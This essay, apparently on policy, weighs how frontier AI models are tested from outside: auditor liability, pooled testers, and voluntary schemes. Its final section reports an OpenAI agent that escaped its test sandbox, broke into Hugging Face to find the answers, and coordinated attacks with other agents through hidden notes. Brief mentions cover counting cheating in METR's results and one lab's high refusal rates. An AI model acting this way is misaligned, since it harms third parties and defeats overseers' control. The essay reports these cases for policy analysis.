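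But a firm with 50 employees that was fully liable for $10 billion in losses would go bankrupt long before the victims had recovered their money. Insurers are already wary of frontier AI, so the firm might not find affordable cover. Small specialist testers would be the most likely to leave the market, while large consultancies with good lawyers would stay. An auditor also has less control over a model than its developer does, so it makes sense for the developer to bear most of the cost.

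These are good reasons to limit an auditor's liability, but not to remove nearly all of it. Germany, for example, caps what financial auditors owe for ordinary negligence. Congress could do the same for IVOs, perhaps at several times the audit fee, and require them to carry insurance up to the cap. The insurer would then have its own reason to check how carefully the IVOs worked. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a middle course, in which auditors who follow established best practices get legal protection designed not to leave a gap in liability. The July bill ties its protection mainly to holding a licence, which demands less care than following best practice in each audit.

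### Whether five developers need a market

Licensing makes most sense when there are many companies to inspect. Governments cannot check every company's accounts themselves, so they let private auditors do it. About five developers matter most at the frontier of AI, and a single public team could learn all their systems. The July bill might produce fewer than ten contracts to supervise, yet it would create a licensing office, expert panels, at least one IVO for each company to hire, and a yearly study of the IVO market by Congress's auditors.

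The licensing office would also need much of the expertise that government supposedly lacks to run tests itself. To approve an IVO's plan, officials have to judge whether its benchmarks and methods are adequate, and to revoke a licence, they have to recognise when those methods have become obsolete. People who can do this could also run some of the tests. Because there are so few developers, a government that can oversee the auditors properly may be able to do the auditors' work itself.

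Fathom and others who favour IVOs reply that private organisations can hire faster, pay more and change their methods without waiting for a new rule. Brundage and colleagues also see private auditors as a way to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical skill. This is a serious advantage when AI companies offer salaries that no civil service can match. Judging a test plan also takes fewer people than carrying it out, so a small expert office might be able to supervise more testing than it could do itself. If the number of very large developers rose from five to 15, the IVOs could grow on fees without asking Congress for money.

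Private reports may also be harder to suppress. In June 2026 the White House stopped the American testing centre from publishing its assessments. The July bill would require the developer to publish a redacted version of each IVO report, and would let state attorneys general request the reports and sue over violations. An administration could still pressure an IVO through its licence, but it would have to deal with several organisations and could revoke a licence only on set legal grounds.

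These replies are strongest for assessments of a whole company, which take months and involve interviews, records and repeated visits. They are weaker for tests that need classified knowledge and for quick second opinions on alarming results. The July bill lets the Under Secretary order a repeat assessment, but only from licensed IVOs, which may have similar methods and the same few clients. A small government team with the right to test models itself could check the IVOs' work and would give the licensing office its own evidence about which auditors to trust.

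## The view that testers should be paid from a common pool and assigned neutrally

Under the licensing plans before Congress, a developer would still choose and pay its own auditor. Supporters of a common pool want developers to pay into one fund instead, with a neutral body deciding who tests which company and for how much. A tester could then report bad news without losing a client, because the developer would have had no say in hiring it.

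### What goes wrong when the client picks the auditor

Under the usual arrangement, called the auditee-pays model, the company being audited pays the auditor. This can bias even an honest auditor. An audit involves many close calls, and an auditor who gives a valued client the benefit of the doubt in most of them will write a report that is too favourable.

The best-known failure is that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and about $27 million for consulting and other work. According to Tech Policy Press, the firm ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year. Enron supplied well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a rule against depending on a single client would not have caught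 the problem. But the account was very important to the Houston partners who ran it. A large consultancy that tests AI models could face the same problem if a developer supplied little of the firm's revenue but paid for one team's jobs.

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that had bundled mortgages into a security could show it to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of the effect. In one, an agency's staff who monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than colleagues on the business side who issued the ratings. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by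 the rated companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

Lawmakers mostly left the payment model unchanged. After Enron, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients, but did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had testified in favour of doing so. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new mortgage-backed or similar security. The final law required a study instead, and the SEC never set up the board. Duflo and her co-authors wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

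### The experiment in Gujarat

By then they had tried such a reform with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent the readings to the regulator. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

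The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
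- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also re-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot from boilers, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-check readings. Auditors seem to have been making up readings that would pass without attracting attention. For all pollutants together, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

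The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants in the old one, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found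 a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have stayed valuable. Without re-checks, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and invented the readings as before. The bonus seems to have had a separate effect, since reported pollution in the new system jumped just as the bonus began. But this comparison over time is weaker evidence than the randomised one.

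The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state, using software that gives neither the auditor nor the regulator any choice. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price.

### How much of this applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries, and there are several reasons to think AI would be harder.

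Smoke from a chimney has a measurable concentration and a legal limit, and a second team can measure it again ten days later. A pool for AI testing could partly copy this re-check by having a second team repeat a random fifth of the tasks on the same version of the model. This would quickly expose a tester that had skipped the work. But it would be risky to pay testers for agreeing with the re-check, as Gujarat did. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how it counted cheating. A tester paid for agreement would use whichever rule it expected the second team to use, even if that rule was wrong.

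Neutral assignment is also harder to protect from favouritism when there are few testers and developers. In its first year, the Gujarat experiment involved 42 audit firms, so an auditor might never see the same plant again. If five AI developers drew at random from four testers every year, each tester would meet each developer about once every four years. A developer would have many chances to reward a friendly tester later, for example with a job or a research contract. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in small markets may have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that recent American history shows concern for reputation is not enough without a regulator.

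Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant that failed to submit an audit, and it punished the worst polluters often enough for honest reports to matter. The European Union can fine a developer or withdraw its model, so a pool there would have similar legal backing. In the United States, more honest reports might change little until someone had a duty to act on them. Neutral assignment can make audits more honest, but it does not bring in companies that avoid them. Around 30% of the plants in the Gujarat study submitted no report in a given year, some because they said the rules did not cover them, and the new system did not noticeably change that.

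### The clearinghouse and the assessment fund

The fullest American proposal is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*, which Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh published in September 2026. They want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse to oversee AI auditing firms. It would accredit firms that met minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Garcia and Siegel Singh would leave the testing to private firms because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. The same decisions could weaken the clearinghouse, because the government would oversee it directly.

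The proposal compares AI with cars, toys, medicines and the accounts of listed companies, where outsiders check what the company claims. Listed companies choose their own auditors, however, which makes the comparison with accounts less helpful. By assigning auditors, the clearinghouse would go further than American financial regulation ever has. Joining would also be voluntary, and the companies most likely to join are those with the least to hide. The government could encourage more to join by buying AI systems only from members, which would matter a great deal to any developer that wanted defence or health contracts.

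In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a plan in Tech Policy Press that relies less on government. Each leading company would give 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to an AI Assessment Fund. They estimated each contribution at $10 million to $50 million, about what a large American company pays for its financial audit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and an independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would move on from a company after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and the fund would penalise companies that retaliated.

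Koivula and Tlaie take their model from German industry. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect boilers. It grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and much else. But brewers had a strong reason to want strict inspectors, because a boiler explosion would destroy the brewery and might kill them. AI developers have a weaker reason, because most of the harm from their models could fall on people outside the company.

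### What happened to the industry's own pool

AI developers have already tried a shared fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund began in October 2023 with a little over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. Those four companies founded the Forum, which is an industry body. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran the fund at first.

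The fund has paid for useful research, but it has never worked as a pool for independent testing. Its first round supported only research on models that were already in use, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The second round gave just over $5 million to 11 groups, chosen from more than 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research received money for software that watches AI agents for scheming, and SecureBio for tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that might lead to large-scale harm. These grants pay for developing methods and do not assign testers to companies that would have preferred a different one.

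In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The companies did not plan this, but an industry body now manages money that was supposed to be kept at arm's length from the industry. A testing pool would need rules, written in advance, about who takes over if its manager closes.

The fund also shows how hard it is to find testers with no financial link to developers. FAR.AI, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights all received grants in the second round and now work on the European AI Office's contract for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A research grant from a shared fund is a much weaker tie than a fee from one company, and excluding these testers because of it would be a mistake. But the AI Office should know about such grants when it reads their advice.

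### Other people who could pay

Brundage and colleagues discuss several alternatives to the auditee-pays model, and combinations of them. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but recommend no single model because there is so little evidence about which works. The problems in the right-hand column below are not taken from their work.

| Who pays | Why the tester might be more independent | Likely problem |
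|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if a tester underestimates a risk | They care only about losses that they cover |
| A pool run by a regulator | The developer can't dismiss the tester | Testers may try to please the regulator |
| Business customers in sectors such as health and finance | They want to know about faults before they buy | They learn little about models that a developer uses only internally |
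| An industry-wide levy | No single developer controls the money | Developers together may control whoever runs it |

Compulsory fees already pay for oversight in other industries. The PCAOB, which oversees financial auditors in the United States, had a budget of about $400 million in 2025. Most of it came from a fee that listed companies must pay, based on their market value. The SEC must approve that budget, according to NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024). The fee pays only for the board, and each company still hires and pays the auditor that the board inspects.

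American drug companies pay the government to review their drugs. In the 2025 financial year, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged about $4.3 million to review a typical application for a new drug with clinical data. The agency's own staff did the review, and a company that disliked the result could not take its drug to another reviewer. These fees cover more than half the cost of the drug review programme. But Congress has to renew them every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the industry over terms such as review speed.

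An AI pool would do the most good if it paid for the tests, as the FDA does, and had a permanent legal right to its fees, as the PCAOB does. If the pool had to negotiate its income with developers every few years, the developers could ask for shorter tests in return.

### A levy of $100 million

Suppose a law required five developers to pay a levy totalling $100 million a year, divided in proportion to what each spent on AI. The companies and figures in this example are invented.

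| Developer | Yearly spending on AI | Payment | Payment if B opts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $80 billion | $40 million | $57.1 million |
| B | $60 billion | $30 million | Nothing |
| C | $40 billion | $20 million | $28.6 million |
| D | $15 billion | $7.5 million | $10.7 million |
| E | $5 billion | $2.5 million | $3.6 million |

Together the companies spend $200 billion a year on AI, so the rate is 0.05%, the same as in Koivula and Tlaie's plan. Each company would pay what it spends on AI in a little over four hours. It would be hard to argue that the payment slows the companies down, though the tests might.

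The last column shows why the levy should be compulsory. If B could opt out and the fund still needed $100 million, everyone else would pay 43% more. A could then save $57 million by leaving too, and would still benefit if the others' tests made customers more confident in AI. If the rate stayed at 0.05%, the others' bills wouldn't rise, but the fund would shrink to $70 million and B would go untested.

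If a thorough programme of tests costs $15 million for each developer, whatever its size, the tests would use $75 million. That would leave $25 million for re-checks, new methods and testing freely downloadable models from foreign companies that pay nothing. E would get far more testing than it paid for, at A's expense. A might object, but a small company can also build a dangerous model. If E had to pay the full $15 million, it would lose 0.3% of its spending, six times the rate that A pays under the levy, and critics could fairly say that safety rules were protecting the largest firms.

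The law would also have to define spending. Koivula and Tlaie would charge a share of capital spending, which would capture the spending of companies that build their own data centres. But a developer that rented computing from a cloud company could spend billions and owe very little. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds already refer to what companies spend on AI development, and a levy could use the same figure, including rented computing.

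### Ties that a pool would not cut

METR takes no money from developers, so its critics focus on its personal ties and its donors. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

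*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds the same pattern across the AI Evaluator Forum, the testers' own network. For example, a member of METR's board had been a founding adviser to Transluce, and the chief executive of another group, Guidelight, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman also objects that many of these organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its donors prioritise preventing AI catastrophes.

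Critics worry that friends and former colleagues at a developer might make a tester too lenient, or that donors who fear a catastrophe might make it too alarmist. METR's published work does not fit either description well. METR reached a reassuring conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, and it opened a report by telling readers how much Anthropic had cut. But a few published reports can't rule out bias in what testers choose to study.

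The testers' defenders say that AI research has always been a small community and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. METR's founder, who posts online as elizabethbarnes, says that developers' safety arguments depend more and more on details of how they trained their models, and that METR needs people who can follow those details. Most of these people could work for a developer, and many have. This is a good reason to hire them, but it also makes conflict-of-interest rules more important.

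AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for frontier AI audits, differs from METR in accepting gifts from current and former employees of frontier developers who are not executives, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Miles Brundage, AVERI's head and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, describes these donors as people who "would love to see more accountability". That may well be true, but employees usually own shares in their company, and a very critical audit could lower their value.

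The AI Evaluator Forum's standard of December 2025 deals with some conflicts of this kind. In a second post, Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's check on employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that it is too lenient about ties to family and friends, and that it lets a tester's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, for example, is one of the philanthropists behind the AI Safety Fund and also led an early investment round in Anthropic. There is no sign that this affected any test, but readers of test results should be able to find out about such a stake.

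A pool would remove the fee but leave all these ties in place. Its administrators could manage the ties better than testers can on their own, because they would decide who got the work. They could require team members to declare past employers, shares, job offers and close relatives at AI companies, and require organisations to declare their main donors' stakes in those companies. People with a conflict involving one company could then sit out tests of that company while their colleagues carried on. Excluding whole organisations would be stricter but might leave nobody qualified to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent tests of frontier AI.

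### Antitrust law, skills and control of the pool

Competition law can forbid rival companies from agreeing on what they will pay a supplier or whom they will refuse to hire. A voluntary pool could come close to doing both, since the largest buyers of AI tests would set a common price and agree on a list of approved testers. It might also let rivals learn one another's release dates. To address these risks, Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund. This would probably help, as long as the companies had no access to its files and no vote on prices. A levy set by law would be safer still, because the companies would be obeying a statute instead of making an agreement.

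Matching testers to the work is a harder problem, because SecureBio and Apollo Research cannot replace each other the way pollution auditors in Gujarat more or less could. Testers would have to be assigned by specialty, and chosen at random only from those who are qualified to test for a particular risk and have no conflicts of interest. If two groups could test for biological weapons risks and one had just spent three years with the company, the other would get the job automatically. Frequent changes would also waste time, because each new team has to learn the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where this learning takes a lot of effort, and three years might be reasonable for AI. A developer could object to a tester for a stated reason, such as poor security, but should not be able to choose the replacement.

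Developers know which testers are good and have not always picked lenient ones, as OpenAI's choices in November suggest. Mowshowitz notes that nobody was forcing the company to act. But politicians and journalists were watching it closely at the time. A developer choosing its fifth auditor in a year with little public attention might care more about avoiding trouble.

Whoever runs the pool would have a great deal of power, since testers would depend on it for most of their income. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Koivula and Tlaie's fund would keep a list of approved test methods, written partly with advice from industry. If companies could block a method, they could prevent an embarrassing test without pressuring a tester. Developers should be able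 to comment on the methods, since they know their models best, but people who do not work for them should make the decision.

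## The view that outside testing should stay voluntary

Supporters of voluntary testing would rather avoid compulsory audits and levies, which give somebody power over who tests an AI model and how. They would let developers decide whether to hire outside testers, and they expect customers and insurers to reward the ones that do. The government would write standards, help buyers recognise competent testers, and examine models that companies choose to submit. The United States, Britain and Singapore each have a version of this approach.

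### The case against a mandate

Testing methods go out of date quickly. Under one scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was already beyond what METR's tasks could reliably measure, so a law requiring those tasks would now make companies pay for an uninformative result. According to Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, participants at a February 2026 workshop noted that typical evaluations use a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge over hundreds of turns of conversation. If the law had required these short tests, companies would have kept paying for them, and testers would have had less reason to develop longer ones.

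This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a much weaker one against a law that sets a goal and lets officials or auditors update the method, as the FRONTIER Act would.

Supporters of voluntary testing also worry that mandates favour large firms. Most of the American bills exempt small developers, so the burden would fall mainly on companies just above the exemption threshold.

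The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries more about politicians. If a company can't earn money from a model until officials approve it, they can demand concessions, which the institute fears could eventually include restrictions on speech. The White House has a different reason for leaving the matter to industry. One official told Curi that the leading companies had not agreed on what they wanted, and that they could throttle their own models if they found the situation so dire.

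### Executive order 14409 and the August framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed executive order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for the most capable models. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences before attackers can use it.

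A company can decline to take part without penalty, according to The Next Web. The order also bars the use of its provisions to create a compulsory licence. This scheme is separate from the American testing centre's agreements with developers and gives a much larger role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks.

Officials finished the framework at the start of August and showed it to selected companies on 4 August, but the White House did not publish it. The companies could not photograph it, so they have been working largely from memory. Most of what outsiders know comes from briefing attendees who spoke to reporters, notably for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). The table combines their accounts with the text of the order.

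| Question | What the scheme provides | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | What "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" mean |
| Which tests? | A classified benchmark of hacking ability | The threshold, and whether officials test for anything else |
| At what stage? | A version close to launch, for up to 30 days | How a company should approach the government |
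| Who decides? | The NSA's director decides which models are covered; officials from several agencies review them | Exactly who gets to see a model |
| What follows a bad result? | The order gives no new power to block a release | Whether the government would use its other powers |

The last question matters most to a company deciding whether to take part. The month Trump signed the order, his administration also restricted Mythos and Fable and delayed GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June, so people with different politics share this view.

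These interventions give developers a reason for caution, because the information a company volunteers could help the government restrict its product. But a company that refuses might attract suspicion. The interventions came before the framework was finished, and they do not show how officials will treat a company that hands over a model under it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions as saying that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". This incentive is much stronger for American companies than for Chinese ones.

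The secrecy also weakens the claim that voluntary schemes are easier on small firms. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework exempts open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. This spares their developers a review, but some developers told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models with apparent government approval. The exemption also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they might extend the scheme to open models.

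A voluntary scheme does not have to be secret. The government could publish the definitions and procedures while keeping the test questions secret. The group Protect Democracy has sued for information about this framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*), but it was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the threshold and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It makes a related proposal that defence research centres assess models for the government and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would add time and cost, but these centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

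The scheme also needs money and people. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing budgets and that 30 days may be too short to identify some risks.

### Self-policing and peer review

On 29 September Trump told reporters that AI companies "have to self-police". He and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had just signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to adopt internal controls, work with an independent external auditor to assess them, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports.

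Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people might oversee it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. The accord also allows for its steps to become law later.

At a December meeting, the task force overseeing the accord and the six companies agreed that the companies would hire auditors by 31 December and that control standards and board reviews would follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company will therefore choose its auditor before anyone has settled what the auditor should check. An auditor can help design good controls but may then find it hard to criticise them.

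Some auditors want the government to set rules for their own profession. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance services. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that without rules, firms that cut corners will undercut careful ones. Established firms would gain from standards they already meet, so they have an interest in recommending them. But they are also supposed to profit from a voluntary market, and they do not expect that market to reward good work without government rules.

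The accord also repeats a promise from 2023, when seven leading companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, under the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies that had signed these or similar pledges. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so some may have done more than their scores suggest, but the public could not tell whether many of the promises had been kept.

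Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals have the skills and computers to do this, and a motive to find faults. Curi reports that some people think competition between the companies makes such reviews unlikely. However, OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models were more willing than its own to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some factual tests.

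The exercise shows that rivals can publish unflattering results about each other. But the models were already on sale, so neither company could delay the other's launch. If reviews affected release dates, each company would have a reason to exaggerate its rival's faults, or both might agree to be lenient. Peer review seems more useful for comparing test methods than for deciding whether a model is safe.

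### Britain starts with the people

The British government wants to build an AI assurance industry without requiring customers to use it. In its September 2025 *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered three ways to improve quality: certifying the professionals who do the work, certifying their methods, or accrediting the firms that employ them.

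The government put professional standards first because accreditation bodies need agreed methods to judge a firm against. They can check whether a laboratory measures lead in water correctly because chemists agree on how to do it, but testers do not yet agree on how to measure whether an AI agent might deceive its user. Accrediting firms too early could give official approval to poor tests or lock them in place. A profession can agree on ethics and basic skills while its methods are still changing, so the government planned to bring together experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and then a skills framework, which could lead to professional certification.

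This order makes sense, but it barely reduces the developer's influence, because a code of ethics offers little protection to an employee whose manager softens a report to keep a client.

The roadmap also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026. According to government figures from 2024, the British AI assurance market had 524 firms with 12,572 employees and added about £1.01 billion to the economy. The fund is worth about 1% of that annual output. It could pay for methods that no single firm would develop, but it is too small to create much demand.

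The market figures are also easy to misread, because only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance and many of the rest sell it alongside consulting or software. Checking recruitment software for bias is useful, but most people who do it could not test a frontier model for biological weapons risks at short notice. The government thought the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035 if it removed barriers to growth. That would require growth of about 18% a year, which could easily come from more of the same kind of work.

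### Singapore starts with the application

Singapore concentrates on AI products in ordinary use. Its AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit set up by the government's media and technology regulator, began a Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI, in fields such as health care and finance, with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair had to decide what could go wrong in one application and how to test for it.

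The pairs found that choosing the test was often harder than running it. A hospital that uses AI to summarise medical records needs to know whether the summaries leave out diagnoses, and a general benchmark will not measure that. Few organisations had suitable test data, so testers had to create some. They learned to check the steps inside an application as well as its final answers, and to use AI models as graders only with careful human checks. The foundation opened a longer-running "sandbox" for such tests in July 2025.

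The AI Verify Foundation has since designed an accreditation scheme for testing firms, which it planned to open in the third quarter of 2026. Under the criteria in its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a firm has to show that it can perform the tests it claims to offer. Assessors check this against guidelines such as Singapore's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The firm also needs a relevant track record, sound finances, enough staff and systems, and a commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, so firms have to show regularly that they have kept up. The foundation may also introduce accredited firms to customers.

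Singapore can accredit firms earlier than Britain because its accreditation covers less. It recognises a firm's ability to do stated tests on applications, and warns buyers that an assessment does not cover later changes to a system or risks that emerge afterwards. This is a sensible way to start a market, but the published criteria do not mention independence from the client, so a firm could meet all of them while earning most of its income from one developer. That would matter a great deal if the public were relying on the result, but it may not matter much when a bank hires a tester to find faults in its own chatbot, because the bank wants to know about them.

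### Procurement and insurance

Governments can create demand for tests by refusing to buy untested products. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* recommends that they review their purchasing rules with this in mind. The American government already does something similar for cloud computing through its FedRAMP programme. A company that wants to host federal data must generally have its security assessed, often by an accredited firm that it pays. No law requires the company to sell to the government, so it can still decline the assessment.

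AI developers clearly want government customers. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for a year. But an agency that has come to depend on a chatbot may be reluctant to stop using it because a test is missing. A purchasing rule also covers only what the government buys.

Insurance can give private customers a financial reason to commission tests. Suppose a hospital group would pay $500,000 a year to insure itself against errors by an AI system, but $350,000 if an approved firm had tested it. If the test costs $100,000, the group saves $50,000 by commissioning it. Insurers have reason to offer this discount only if they know that tested systems cause fewer losses. A few have begun to find out whether they do. Since 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, has sold cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse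 than expected. It assesses the tool before insuring it.

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme suggests how much these incentives might achieve. Since 2014 the government has required this basic cybersecurity certificate for some of its contracts, and many small firms that obtain it also get insurance. According to government figures, organisations with the scheme's controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims, though part of the difference may be that careful organisations are more likely to join. Yet after more than ten years, only about 3% of British businesses say in official surveys that they follow the scheme.

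Demand for AI assurance seems to be at a similarly early stage. Fathom lists insurance among the possible incentives for developers, but participants at its workshop said industry demand was still too weak and investors hesitated to fund testing firms. The participants blamed this largely on a lack of visibility. Advertising accredited firms, as Singapore plans to do, may help with ordinary applications, but it will do less for frontier models because the few companies that build them already know who the testers are.

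### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an experimental AI agent had escaped from a restricted environment during a cybersecurity test. The agent had broken into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the test's answers, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *白宫将于周二会晤AI巨头 讨论前沿模型安全测试框架* (2026). Nolan summarises further details that OpenAI researchers later gave at a security conference. They traced the incident to early May, when agents struggling with their tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial methods of attack and handed tasks to one another.

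Voluntary openness achieved a lot in this case. OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and its researchers explained it in public. METR carried out an outside investigation. By September, OpenAI had also identified six more incidents and proposed a public reporting system in which outside auditors would help with complex cases. A legal requirement might have produced a shorter, more defensive account, written mainly by lawyers.

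But METR had no legal right to the evidence, much of which was in OpenAI's systems. The National Transportation Safety Board can investigate an American plane crash without the airline's invitation and can demand records. Nobody had similar powers over OpenAI, so METR's investigation depended on the company's cooperation. Some critics also distrusted METR because of its staff's personal ties to AI companies, and there was no public investigator to give a second opinion.

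The August framework would probably not have prevented the incident. Under it, the government asks companies for versions of models that are close to launch, while these agents were working inside OpenAI. Its benchmark measures how well a model can hack, not whether the model will attack a real company when its task becomes difficult. The White House completed the framework after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but the final copy contained no process for reporting such incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. State laws did not cover this kind of case, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

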